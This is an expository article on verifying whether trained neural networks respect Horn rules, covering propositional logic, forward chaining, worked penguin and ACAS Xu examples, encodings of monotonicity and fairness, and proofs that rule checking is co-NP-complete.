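# Checking a neural network against Horn rules about its domain

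## Horn rules, and what it means for a network to respect them

A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, and nobody writes down the conditions under which it should answer yes or no. People who know the domain can often state some of those conditions with confidence, such as that a penguin is a bird or that no blood sample has both a low and a high iron concentration. Neural network verification tests or proves whether a trained network meets conditions stated in advance. One version of the task uses Horn rules, which are if-then statements whose "if" part is a list of facts joined by "and", and whose "then" part is one fact or a contradiction. The specification is a set of Horn rules that experts hold to be true of the domain, called the background rules, and the task is to check whether the network ever accepts a case that these rules forbid.

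In *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks with Partial Interpretations*, Persia and Ozaki (2022) set out to extract rules from a trained network, using a program that learns Horn rules by querying the network. The program can start with no rules or with a set of Horn rules assumed true of the domain. Persia and Ozaki add, in one sentence, that these background rules can also be used to check whether the network has desirable properties, but they give no procedure for the check and report no experiment on it. Ozaki states the aim of checking networks against rules more directly in the outline of a master's project, on a staff page at the University of Bergen. Ozaki argues there that any method that generalises from examples may fail, so one can define rules that a network should follow and look for ways to verify that it follows them. The student is to study an algorithm that learns Horn rules,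 implement it and apply it to the verification of networks.

### Variables, clauses and rules

The logic here is propositional, so its smallest parts are whole statements that are either true or false. Each variable stands for one statement. For example, *penguin* could stand for "the animal is a penguin". An interpretation assigns true or false to every variable, and can be written compactly by listing only the true ones. With the variables *penguin*, *bird* and *flies*, the interpretation {penguin, bird} describes a penguin that is a bird and does not fly, while {} describes something that is not a penguin, is not a bird and does not fly. There are 2ⁿ interpretations of n variables, so these three variables have eight. A partial interpretation leaves some variables unknown, as when a patient's record lacks a test result.

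A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is a set of literals joined by "or". A clause is Horn if at most one of its literals is unnegated. The clause ¬penguin ∨ bird ("not a penguin, or a bird") qualifies, and it means the same as penguin → bird. In general,

¬p₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬pₖ ∨ q  is equivalent to  p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₖ → q.

The left side of the arrow is the rule's antecedent and the right side is its consequent. If a clause has no unnegated variable, the consequent is ⊥, the symbol for falsity. For example, the clause ¬penguin ∨ ¬flies becomes penguin ∧ flies → ⊥, which means that the two variables cannot both be true. A clause that consists of a single unnegated variable is also Horn, and it states a fact.

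In the set notation of *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023), an interpretation breaks a rule exactly when it contains every variable in the antecedent but not the consequent. Since ⊥ is false everywhere, an interpretation breaks a rule that ends in ⊥ whenever it contains the whole antecedent. If any antecedent variable is missing, the interpretation satisfies the rule, whatever else is true in it. For example, {bird, flies} satisfies penguin → bird because it does not contain penguin.

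### Why Horn rules are easy to reason with

Forward chaining is the standard method for finding everything that follows from a few known facts under a set of Horn rules. A program keeps a queue of variables known to be true and, for each rule, a count of the antecedent variables not yet established. It takes each variable from the queue in turn and lowers by one the count of every rule whose antecedent contains it. When a rule's count reaches zero, the rule fires and its consequent joins the queue.

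For the rules penguin → bird and penguin ∧ flies → ⊥, the counts of unmet conditions start at one and two. If *penguin* is the only known fact, the first rule fires and adds *bird*, the second rule's count drops to one, and the run ends with {penguin, bird}. If *flies* is also known, the second rule's count reaches zero too. Its consequent is ⊥, so the run stops, which shows that no interpretation containing both facts satisfies the rules.

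The program adds a variable to the queue only when the rules force it to, so every satisfying interpretation that contains the starting facts must also contain that variable. If the queue empties before the program reaches ⊥, the variables established so far form the smallest interpretation that contains the starting facts and satisfies all the rules. Each variable leaves the queue at most once, and each appearance of a variable in an antecedent requires one subtraction. Garg's *A Systematic Approach to Algorithms* therefore gives the running time as O(n + L), where n is the number of variables and L is the total number of literals in the rules.

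A clause with two unnegated variables would spoil this. Given the fact *bird* and the rule bird → flies ∨ swims, a program has to try one alternative and may have to come back for the other, and with many such clauses the combinations multiply. Deciding whether an unrestricted set of clauses has a satisfying interpretation is NP-complete, and all known algorithms for NP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

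Forward chaining also determines whether a set of Horn rules *entails* another Horn rule, meaning that every interpretation that satisfies the set also satisfies the new rule. The program assumes the new rule's antecedent, chains forward, and checks whether it derives the new rule's consequent or ⊥. An expert can use this test before checking a network to find background rules that are redundant or that together make an important case impossible.

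Horn rules have another property that matters for networks. If two interpretations satisfy a set of Horn rules, so does their intersection, in which a variable is true exactly when it is true in both. To see why, suppose x and y satisfy a rule with antecedent A and consequent q, and x ∩ y contains all of A. Then x and y both contain A, so both contain q. Hence x ∩ y contains q and satisfies the rule. If the consequent is ⊥, neither x nor y can contain all of A, so their intersection cannot either.

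Conversely, if a set of interpretations is closed under intersection, some set of Horn rules is satisfied by exactly those interpretations. Kautz, Kearns and Selman (1993) credit this to a 1943 result by McKinsey in *Reasoning With Characteristic Models*. The set of interpretations that satisfy the clause bird ∨ fish is not closed under intersection, because {bird} and {fish} both satisfy the clause but their intersection, {}, does not. Therefore, no set of Horn rules is equivalent to that clause.

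### From a trained network to a formula

Horn rules can be applied to a network only when its inputs and output are true-or-false values. Many features are numbers, so their range is usually cut into intervals, each with its own variable. Persia and Ozaki did this with medical records, splitting each numerical feature into low, middle and high. For packs of cigarettes smoked per year, which run from 0 to 510 in their data, they give cuts at 50 and 200 as an example. A patient who smokes 120 packs then makes the "middle" variable true and the other two false. The encoding also adds some background rules, such as low ∧ high → ⊥.

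For some models, cutting numeric inputs into intervals loses nothing. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, describes a decision tree that classifies people by age and body mass index (BMI). The tree compares age only with 18 and 40, and BMI only with 25, 27 and 30. Those thresholds divide all possible people into twelve groups, and everyone within a group gets the same answer. A formula can therefore describe the "yes" class exactly: people under 18 with a BMI of at least 30, people from 18 up to 40 with a BMI of at least 27, and people of 40 or over with a BMI of at least 25. A neural network that takes raw numbers may change its answer in the middle of an interval, which can introduce errors. Persia and Ozaki avoided that particular problem by training their network on the intervals themselves.

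Once the inputs are Boolean and the output is yes or no, the network is a Boolean function, however messy its weights. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a single artificial neuron. It has three inputs A, B and C, each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 exactly when

1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52.

If C is 0, either A or B is enough to pass the threshold. If C is 1, both are needed, since A alone gives 0.10 and B alone gives −0.10, while the two together give 1.05. The neuron therefore computes the Boolean function (¬C ∧ (A ∨ B)) ∨ (C ∧ A ∧ B). In a larger network with a yes-or-no step at every neuron, each neuron passes a Boolean value to the next, so the whole network is also a Boolean function. Other kinds of neuron pass on real numbers, but the network is still a Boolean function as long as its inputs are Boolean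 and a threshold turns the final number into yes or no.

The network accepts an interpretation if it outputs yes for that interpretation, and rejects it otherwise. The *network's formula* is the propositional formula that exactly the accepted interpretations satisfy. This formula always exists because there are finitely many interpretations, so the accepted ones could in principle be listed. In practice there are too many interpretations to do this. The medical data, after the cuts, had 102 variables, which gives about 5 × 10³⁰ interpretations.

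Persia and Ozaki define a partial interpretation as satisfying a formula if some way of filling in its unknown values satisfies the formula. They assume that a network trained on partial interpretations matches some formula in this sense, but training does not guarantee this. A network that takes "unknown" as an input value could accept a record with an unknown value but reject every completed version of that record, and then no formula would fit all its outputs. The definition of respecting a rule uses full interpretations, for which this problem does not arise.

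### Respecting a rule

A network *respects* a rule if it accepts no interpretation that breaks the rule. Equivalently, the network's formula entails the rule. A *violation* is an interpretation that the network accepts but that breaks at least one of the background rules. One violation is enough to show that the network does not respect the rules, whereas concluding that it does requires that every interpretation it accepts satisfy all of them.

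Entailment is transitive, so a network that respects penguin → bird and bird → feathered must also respect penguin → feathered. The expert therefore need not list every consequence of the background rules, and the checker need not test those consequences separately.

A network can respect Horn rules even if its own formula is not Horn. Shi and colleagues' neuron accepts {A}, {B}, {A, B} and {A, B, C}. It rejects {}, the intersection of {A} and {B}, so its accepted set is not closed under intersection and no set of Horn rules is equivalent to its formula. It still respects the Horn rules C → A and C → B, because the only accepted interpretation that contains C also contains A and B. These rules leave out the clause A ∨ B, which every accepted interpretation also satisfies. Blum and colleagues consider it very unlikely that a trained network would match a set of Horn rules exactly, and this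 seems right, since even a single neuron can fall outside the Horn class.

For such networks they use the *Horn envelope*, the smallest set of Horn rules equivalent to all the Horn rules that the formula entails. The neuron's envelope is the pair C → A and C → B. Five interpretations satisfy it, the four accepted ones and {}, and closing the accepted set under intersection gives the same five. The envelope accepts more than the network does, but it is enough for checking Horn rules, because a network respects a Horn rule if and only if its envelope entails that rule. Anyone who has the envelope can therefore test each background rule by forward chaining, in time proportional to the size of the rules. So a method for extracting Horn rules from a network is also, at least in principle, a method for checking it, though getting the envelope can take a lot of computation.

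### Penguins, worked in full

Take the variables *penguin*, *bird* and *flies* and the background rules penguin → bird and penguin ∧ flies → ⊥. Suppose a trained network accepts {}, {bird}, {bird, flies}, {penguin, bird} and {penguin, bird, flies}, and rejects the other three interpretations. There are only eight interpretations, so the whole check fits in a table.

| Interpretation | penguin → bird | penguin ∧ flies → ⊥ | Network | Result |
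|---|---|---|---|---|
| {} | satisfied | satisfied | accepts | no conflict |
| {bird} | satisfied | satisfied | accepts | no conflict |
| {flies} | satisfied | satisfied | rejects | stricter than the rules |
| {bird, flies} | satisfied | satisfied | accepts | no conflict |
| {penguin} | broken | satisfied | rejects | no conflict |
| {penguin, bird} | satisfied | satisfied | accepts | no conflict |
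| {penguin, flies} | broken | broken | rejects | no conflict |
| {penguin, bird, flies} | satisfied | broken | accepts | **violation** |

The network respects penguin → bird. It accepts two interpretations that contain *penguin*, and both contain *bird*. It does not respect penguin ∧ flies → ⊥, because it accepts {penguin, bird, flies}.

The choice of test cases matters even in an example this small. A tester who tried only {}, {bird} and {bird, flies} would find no violation of either rule, because none of them makes either rule's antecedent true. Such a *vacuous pass* gives no information about how the network treats penguins.

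The network also rejects {flies}, although both background rules allow it. An expert may well think this is wrong, since something that flies and is not a bird might be a bat. But it is not a violation, because the background rules only list what must not happen, and a network may be stricter than they are. Here the accepted set happens to be closed under intersection, so the network's formula is equivalent to a set of two Horn rules, penguin → bird and flies → bird. The network therefore follows the first background rule but not the second, and it rejects {flies} because it also follows a rule that is not in the background, that everything that flies is a bird.

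Respecting the background rules is therefore weaker than agreeing with them. The network and the rules disagree on two of the eight interpretations, {flies} and {penguin, bird, flies}, but only the second is a violation. A network that rejects every interpretation respects every possible rule but is useless. No rule of this kind can require the network to accept an interpretation, so a check for violations needs to be paired with a separate measure of accuracy.

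### Conditions on inputs and outputs

Most work on neural network verification states the question differently. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form, which has a condition P on the input, a condition Q on the output, and the claim that P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every input x of the network f. A counterexample is an input that meets P but whose output fails Q. The paper's practical example is ACAS Xu, a benchmark built on a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The network takes five measurements of the positions and speeds of two aircraft and chooses among five advisories. One property written by the system's engineers is that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and moving towards its own. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*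 (Wurm, 2025) uses the same form for rules that other programs have extracted from networks. Its simplest class of rules builds conditions from intervals on single inputs and outputs, so it also covers variables that stand for intervals.

Any Horn rule about accepted interpretations can be restated as an input condition and an output condition. The input condition describes the interpretations that violate the rule, and the output condition is that the network rejects them. For penguin → bird, the input condition is that *penguin* is true and *bird* is false. For penguin ∧ flies → ⊥, it is that *penguin* and *flies* are both true. The checker holds the inputs named in the rule at these values and checks that the network rejects for every setting of the other inputs.

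Existing solvers can take such claims as input, many of them in a shared language called VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) supplies the formal syntax and semantics that the first version lacked. A query declares the network's inputs and outputs and lists constraints on them, and the solver looks for values that meet all the constraints at once. The user therefore has to describe a violation of the rule rather than the rule itself, which Cordeiro and colleagues count among the inconveniences of the original language. For the second penguin rule, the query would fix *penguin* and *flies* at 1 and require the output "accept". It would also have to restrict *bird* to 0 or 1. Otherwise, a solver that works with real numbers could return a counterexample in which *bird* equals 0.5, which corresponds to no interpretation.

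The translation also works in reverse, for a network that predicts something instead of judging a complete description. The prediction becomes an extra variable, and an interpretation counts as accepted when its value for that variable matches the network's output. The ACAS Xu property then becomes a Horn rule with consequent ⊥: ahead ∧ approaching ∧ clear-of-conflict → ⊥. A rule whose consequent is the predicted variable now requires a positive answer, which no rule could do when the network only accepted or rejected.

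Rules about the inputs alone are best moved into the input condition, where they limit the check to cases that can occur. Otherwise, a network that predicts *flies* from *penguin* and *bird* "breaks" penguin → bird whatever its weights are, because it returns some answer even for a penguin that is not a bird. Cordeiro and colleagues argue more generally that there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on inputs the network will never receive.

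In Persia and Ozaki's medical experiment, survival was one of the network's inputs, and the network's task was to accept or reject the whole record. Their rules are therefore not rules for a predictor, even though they end in "survives".

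## Which desirable properties can be written as Horn rules

A Horn rule can express either that some facts together guarantee another fact or that some facts never occur together. Much of what experts want from a network takes one of these forms. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote 243 requirements by hand for networks that label road scenes filmed from a self-driving car. For each box around an object in the video, a network predicts which of 41 labels apply, such as *pedestrian*, *crossing* or *red*. Each label is a variable, and a network breaks a requirement when it gives a box a forbidden set of labels. Of the 243 requirements, 215 are Horn rules.

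### Four kinds of rule that fit

Class membership can be written as a rule such as penguin → bird, which means that anything in the narrower class must also be in the broader one. Datasets whose labels form a hierarchy provide many rules of this type. The road requirements contain one implication between two labels, push-object → pedestrian, since only pedestrians push things like trolleys.

The other 214 Horn rules express mutual exclusion. For example, red ∧ green → ⊥ means that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. There are so many because each rule covers only one pair of labels, so limiting an object to at most one of ten types takes 45 rules.

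A rule can also give a sufficient condition for an output. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. One is that the network advises "strong right" if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left:

near ∧ from-left → strong-right

The formal version gives a range for each of the network's five inputs, such as a distance of 250 to 400 feet, and each range can serve as a variable. The network satisfies the rule only if it advises "strong right" for every combination of real numbers within those ranges.

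Finally, a rule can forbid an output under given conditions. Another of the ten properties is that the network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. There are two strong turns, so this takes two rules:

large-separation ∧ strong-left → ⊥

large-separation ∧ strong-right → ⊥

Other properties also split into several Horn rules. A rule with an "or" in its antecedent, such as a ∨ b → c, is equivalent to the pair a → c and b → c. Wurm also studies rules whose condition is that at least, at most or exactly some number of listed facts hold. For example, "if at least two of these three symptoms are present, the patient is ill" splits into three Horn rules, one for each pair of symptoms. The number of rules can grow quickly. A condition of at least 10 symptoms out of 20 needs 184,756 rules. "At most" conditions pose a different problem because they depend on some facts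 being false.

### Negation by duplicated variables

The antecedent of a Horn rule cannot require that something be false. For example, Persia and Ozaki's rule ¬sunny ∧ happy → board-games is not Horn, because as a clause it is sunny ∨ ¬happy ∨ board-games, which has two unnegated variables. A negation in the consequent can be expressed by moving the variable to the antecedent. The rule empty-fridge ∧ hungry → ¬happy is equivalent to empty-fridge ∧ hungry ∧ happy → ⊥, which is Horn, although Persia and Ozaki list it as inexpressible.

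For negations in the antecedent, Persia and Ozaki duplicate the variables. Each variable v gets a twin v̂ that stands for "not v". If *not-sunny* is the twin of *sunny*, the rule becomes not-sunny ∧ happy → board-games, which contains no negation sign. Doing this for all 102 variables in their medical data gave them 204. As far as the logic is concerned, however, *not-sunny* is just another variable, so something has to link it to *sunny*. Persia and Ozaki assume a background rule for each pair:

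v ∧ v̂ → ⊥

This rule prevents both twins from being true. Real negation also requires at least one of them to be true, but the clause for that, v ∨ v̂, is not Horn. No other set of Horn rules can replace it, for the same reason as with bird ∨ fish. Horn rules that allow both {v} and {v̂} must also allow their intersection, {}, where both twins are false. Persia and Ozaki therefore call this a "weak" form of negation.

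The gap affects both testing and reasoning. In the interpretation {happy}, *sunny* and *not-sunny* are both false, so the rule not-sunny ∧ happy → board-games is satisfied vacuously. Tests on such inputs therefore pass vacuously. The rules sunny → jogging and not-sunny → jogging should together imply that *jogging* is always true, but forward chaining starts with neither *sunny* nor *not-sunny*, so neither rule fires.

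Logicians call this doubling the dual-rail encoding, and for some purposes it is useful that both twins can be false. *Bounds on the size of PC and URC formulas* (2020) uses the encoding for partial assignments, where two false twins mean that a variable has no value yet. This would also suit a medical record with a missing test result. *Horn Maximum Satisfiability* (2017) uses twins to turn any set of clauses into Horn clauses, and enforces the missing half of negation, that at least one twin in each pair is true, by counting. If the original clauses have N variables, they are satisfiable exactly when some solution of the Horn version makes at least N of the 2N twins true. Since no pair can have both twins true, such a solution must have exactly one true twin in every pair.

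A checker who controls the test inputs can avoid the problem by computing each twin from its original, so that exactly one of the two is always true. The twin then works as a real negation, because every test input satisfies the missing clause.

### When a rule should be absent

Some desirable properties require that a model not entail a particular rule. For example, an unbiased model should not entail nurse ∧ male → ⊥, which means that no nurse is male. Blum and colleagues extracted this rule from BERT models, which are language models that fill in missing words. In their experiment, each interpretation describes a person by birth period, continent, occupation and gender. A program turns everything except the gender into a sentence with a missing pronoun, and the model fills in the pronoun. The model accepts the interpretation if the pronoun matches the gender.

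The rule therefore means that the model never chooses "He" for a nurse, whatever the birth period and continent. A single description of a nurse for which the model chooses "He" shows that it does not entail the rule, but to show that it does, a checker has to cover every description. That is easy here because there are only 60 descriptions (five birth periods and nine continent values, and either field may be blank). In the medical data, a rule that mentions two of the 102 variables leaves 100 free, which gives about 10³⁰ combinations.

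The absence of a rule is weak evidence of fairness, because one counterexample is enough to refute the rule. A model that chose "He" for one of the 60 nurses and "She" for the other 59 would pass. A stricter check could also require the absence of narrower rules, such as nurse ∧ male ∧ europe → ⊥. Unlike background rules, these requirements are met only if the network accepts certain interpretations, so a network that rejects every interpretation fails them all.

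### Conclusions that contain "or"

Each of the 28 road requirements that are not Horn has at least two unnegated labels. In 26 of them, the conclusion contains alternatives, as in crossing → pedestrian ∨ cyclist. The other two require at least one label from a list, for example that every box contain some kind of road user or traffic light.

Prohibitions can sometimes replace a rule that concludes "A or B". One of Katz and colleagues' ACAS Xu properties is that, in a certain situation, the advisory is either "clear of conflict" or "weak left". If no advisories tie, three Horn rules that forbid the other three advisories in that situation are equivalent. This fails if the network can choose none of the options. The road requirements include car ∧ crossing → ⊥ and similar rules for other vehicles, but a box whose only label is *crossing* satisfies them all and still breaks crossing → pedestrian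 ∨ cyclist.

Duplicated variables offer a more general solution. Blum and colleagues remove each variable from the conclusion and put its twin in the antecedent, which turns the road requirement into a Horn rule:

crossing ∧ not-pedestrian ∧ not-cyclist → ⊥

The rewritten rule means the same as the original if exactly one twin in every pair is true. Blum and colleagues prove that the Horn envelope of the rewritten rule, taken together with full negation, also contains rules such as crossing ∧ not-pedestrian → cyclist. But {crossing} satisfies the whole envelope, because *pedestrian*, *cyclist* and their twins are all false in it. The rewriting therefore works only if the checker also restricts the inputs.

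### Probabilities and degrees

A Horn rule must hold without exception, so it cannot express what is only usually true. The rule bird → flies is false because of penguins, no matter how many other birds fly. Similarly, Giunchiglia and colleagues left out the requirement that pedestrians cross at crossings because real pedestrians do not always do so.

A property that compares an output with a fixed threshold can be written as a Horn rule. For example, one ACAS Xu property is that the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500 when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. "The score is above 1500" can be a variable, and a rule can forbid it from being true under those conditions.

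However, a threshold discards how far a value is from it. For one male nurse in Blum and colleagues' data, a model gave "She" a probability of 0.79 and "He" a probability of 0.07. The model would also have rejected this interpretation at 0.51 against 0.49. A model that slightly prefers "She" for every nurse therefore entails nurse ∧ male → ⊥, just as an almost certain model does, so the rule shows that the preference is consistent but not how strong it is.

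Words such as "big" and "small" have no fixed threshold. Wurm interprets rules such as "if x₁ and x₃ are big and x₂ is small, then the output is big" as comparisons: if x₁ and x₃ do not fall and x₂ does not rise, the output does not fall. This makes the rule exact, but it now concerns two inputs to the network instead of one.

### Properties that compare two inputs

A network is monotone in a risk factor if raising that factor never lowers the risk score. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), regulation requires monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support. Robustness means that a small change to the input does not change the answer much. Equal treatment means that two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, get the same answer. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications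 using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) defines all three as hyperproperties, properties that relate several runs of the same network.

Boetius and Leue use robustness to explain why one run of the network is not always enough. If the requirement concerns the surroundings of one known input, the correct answer is fixed, so a single nearby input with a different answer is a violation. A requirement that covers all possible inputs has no fixed answer to compare with, so only a pair of inputs can reveal a violation. But if every two neighbouring inputs had to get the same answer, the network would have to give that answer everywhere, since a chain of small steps connects any two inputs. Boetius and Leue therefore allow small changes in the scores, or an extra output that marks inputs where the network is not robust.

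No set of Horn rules can express monotonicity, robustness or equal treatment. A network that accepts every interpretation has all three properties. If a set of rules expressed one of them, this network would respect the rules, so every interpretation would satisfy them. But then every network would respect the rules, including networks that lack the property.

### Two copies side by side

Wurm gets around this by changing the network. Let N be the original network, and let N(x)ᵢ be its i-th output for the input x. Wurm states monotonicity as follows:

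for all inputs x and y, if Ax ≤ Ay, then N(x)ᵢ ≤ N(y)ᵢ.

Each row of the matrix A gives a weighted sum of an input's features, and y's sum must be at least as large as x's for every row. To let one risk factor rise while everything else stays the same, A needs a row with weight 1 on that factor, and two rows for each other feature, with weights 1 and −1, which force x and y to agree on it. Without these paired rows, the rule would force the output to depend on the one factor alone. Boetius and Leue's formal definition of monotonicity, read literally, has this problem because it puts no condition on the other features.

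Wurm then builds a larger network, N′, that takes the pair (x, y) as input, passes x through one copy of N and y through another, and outputs both results. The copies aren't connected to each other, so N′ is an ordinary network with the same kinds of neuron as N. Monotonicity of N becomes a rule about single runs of N′, with the input condition Ax ≤ Ay and the output condition N(x)ᵢ ≤ N(y)ᵢ. A counterexample is a single input (x, y) to N′.

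*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) calls this technique self-composition. Katz and colleagues had already used two copies of a network to check robustness over all inputs, but they could prove it only for small networks, partly because the second copy doubles the number of neurons. Boetius and Leue add two small, hand-built networks so that existing verifiers can handle the comparison. One generates the pairs of inputs and the other compares the outputs. For monotonicity, the generator puts the smaller value of the risk factor in the first input and the larger value in the second. Boetius and Leue leave experiments with this method to future work.

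The resulting rule is ordinary in the sense that it has one input condition and one output condition, but it is not a plain Horn rule. Its conditions compare pairs of numbers, and intervals on single inputs cannot state exactly that one number is no larger than another. If all the values are Boolean, the numbers disappear but a negation remains. Suppose that both copies receive the same description of a patient except for the variable *smoker*. Monotonicity then requires

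¬smoker₁ ∧ smoker₂ ∧ high-risk₁ → high-risk₂.

The rule is not Horn because its antecedent contains a negated variable. A checker could fix *smoker* as false in the first copy and true in the second, which leaves high-risk₁ → high-risk₂. This has the form of a Horn rule, and adding its converse would express equal treatment of smokers and non-smokers. But its variables describe two hypothetical patients, whereas a background rule describes one case in the domain. A program that extracts Horn rules from the original network cannot express this rule.

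### The internal computation

Rules over inputs and outputs cannot describe how a network arrives at its answers. Two networks that accept the same interpretations respect the same rules, even if their internal computations are completely different. A network may respect penguin → bird only because it rejects everything without feathers. Two-copy rules have the same limitation. Boetius and Leue point out that a designer can trivially achieve equal treatment by withholding the sensitive attribute from the network, but that this is not enough for fairness in practice. The network may still rely on other inputs correlated with the attribute.

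Rules about the computation itself need conditions on the neurons between input and output. For example, *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) infers patterns in these neurons' values that guarantee a particular ACAS Xu advisory. It proves the guarantee with a version of the Reluplex solver modified to constrain those neurons.

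## What theory says about the cost of a check

A checker could determine whether a network obeys a Horn rule by running the network on every interpretation that breaks the rule. The rule fixes the variables it mentions and leaves the others free, so f free variables give 2^f interpretations to run. Twenty free variables require about a million runs, which is manageable for a small network, but each additional variable doubles the number. Complexity results by Wurm make it very unlikely that a cleverer method could avoid this growth on every network.

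### Easy to refute, hard to confirm

Once somebody has found a violation, it is easy to confirm by running the network on that one interpretation and seeing that it accepts. Nobody knows of similarly short evidence that would work for every network that respects a rule, because a network respects a rule only if none of the interpretations is a violation.

Problems of this kind belong to the class co-NP. Every "no" answer to such a problem has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In the better-known class NP, the "yes" answers have certificates. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check.

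Wurm proves that deciding whether a rule holds of a network is co-NP-complete for both ReLU and Boolean networks. In a ReLU network, each neuron outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. In a Boolean network, each neuron outputs 0 or 1, and all weights are −1, 0 or 1. A problem is co-NP-complete if it is in co-NP and every other problem in co-NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one co-NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them.

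If a polynomial-time method existed for every such check, P would equal NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin reported that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. Even if they do differ, it does not follow that the hardest checks take exponential time. The usual argument for that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast the time needed to solve satisfiability problems must grow. Popular AI (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that OpenAI had announced a disproof by an AI system in October 2026 and published a computer-checkable version. Disproving the hypothesis does not make P equal to NP, so the time a check takes may still grow faster than every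 polynomial.

For a Boolean network, the certificate is the violating interpretation. A ReLU network that takes real numbers has infinitely many possible inputs, so Wurm's certificate instead lists which neurons have a positive weighted sum and which of the rule's conditions hold. Given that list, every neuron's output is a linear expression in the inputs, so the checker only has to decide whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution, which takes polynomial time. Earlier work had studied the opposite question of whether some valid input produces a valid output. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original proof that this question is NP-complete.

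### Turning a satisfiability problem into a network

Wurm shows that rule checking is hard by starting from 3SAT, a problem already known to be hard. The input is a list of clauses with three literals each, and the question is whether any interpretation satisfies all of them. Wurm translates the clauses into a network that tests them. Wurm's later paper, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, has a tidier version of the construction.

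For the two clauses a ∨ b ∨ c and ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c, the network has one input per variable and computes its output in three steps. In these steps, "clipped" means that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1, which two ReLU neurons can do.

1. For each input x, the network computes 2x − 1, clipped, as the value of the variable, and 1 − 2x, clipped, as the value of its negation. An input of 1 gives the values 1 and 0, and an input of 0 gives 0 and 1.
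2. For each clause, it adds the values of the three literals and clips the sum. The result is 1 if any literal is true and 0 if none is.
3. It adds the results for all m clauses and subtracts m − 1, and a last ReLU neuron turns negative totals into 0. The output is 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise.

For the interpretation {a}, the first clause is true because of a and the second because of ¬b, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1. For {a, b}, the second clause is false, so the output is 1 − 1 = 0.

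For inputs between 0 and 1, any literal that is false after rounding has the value 0 before rounding. For example, an input of 0.7 gives its variable the value 0.4 and the negation the value 0. If a clause is false after the inputs are rounded, it therefore has the value 0 before rounding, and so does the output. The network outputs 0 on every input exactly when no interpretation satisfies the clauses.

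The translation also takes little computation. For n variables and m clauses, the network needs 4n + 2m + 2 neurons besides its inputs, or about 1,200 for 100 variables and 400 clauses. Any method that could quickly decide whether such networks ever output 1 could therefore be used to solve 3SAT quickly.

### Horn rules are no easier to check

Horn rules are hard to check against a network, even though forward chaining makes them easy to reason with. The shortest Horn rule, ⊤ → ⊥, is enough to show this. Its antecedent is empty, written ⊤, and always true. Every interpretation therefore breaks the rule, so a network respects it only by accepting nothing. If the 3SAT network accepts when its output is 1, it respects ⊤ → ⊥ exactly when the clauses have no satisfying interpretation.

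Ordinary rules are no easier to check. Suppose a network accepts an interpretation if and only if *penguin* is true, *bird* is false and the remaining variables satisfy a list of clauses. The network respects penguin → bird exactly when no assignment satisfies the clauses. Forward chaining can quickly check whether a set of Horn rules entails a single Horn rule, but a network replaces that set with an arbitrary formula.

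Wurm's proof for Boolean networks does not establish this, because it relies on a rule that is not Horn. It puts the hard formula into the rule's condition and adds an impossible conclusion, so the problem is hard whatever the network does. A Horn rule's condition cannot contain such a formula. But Wurm notes that Boolean networks can efficiently simulate any Boolean circuit, so we can put the hard formula in the network instead, which makes checking ⊤ → ⊥ just as hard.

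Hard cases do not need many neurons either. Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network with Boolean inputs always outputs 0, even if it has only three hidden neurons. They start from the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each number gets an input that puts it in the first group, and one extra input switches the network on. If W is the total of all the numbers and s is the sum of the first group, the switched-on network computes

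1/W − |s/W − 1/2|

and accepts if the result is positive. For 1, 2 and 3, the group {3} has half the total, so the result is 1/6 and the network accepts. For 1, 2 and 5, the closest split is 5 against 3, which gives 1/8 − 1/8 = 0, so the network accepts nothing. (If W is odd, no equal split exists, so only even totals matter.) This kind of hardness depends on very precise weights, since a standard method solves the splitting problem quickly when the numbers are small. In the 3SAT construction, the weights are simple but the network grows with the number of clauses.

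*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that without the ReLU steps, when every neuron simply passes on its weighted sum, the search for a violation becomes a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. A single neuron with a threshold is even easier to check. Shi and colleagues' neuron accepts when 1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52. It would violate C → A if it accepted an input with C = 1 and A = 0. Among such inputs, the sum is highest when B = 1, because B's weight is positive. That sum is −0.10, which is below the threshold, so the neuron rejects all of them and satisfies the rule.

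Searching for rules can be harder than checking them. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* considers backdoors, which are patterns in a fixed group of inputs that force a certain answer whatever the other inputs are. If each input in the group can take only finitely many values, deciding whether a ReLU network has such a pattern is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP and co-NP. "This pattern forces this answer" is itself a rule, so if an expert writes it down in advance, the checker doesn't have to search for the pattern. Checking monotonicity requires two copies of the network, but for ReLU networks it is still co-NP-complete, like checking ordinary rules.

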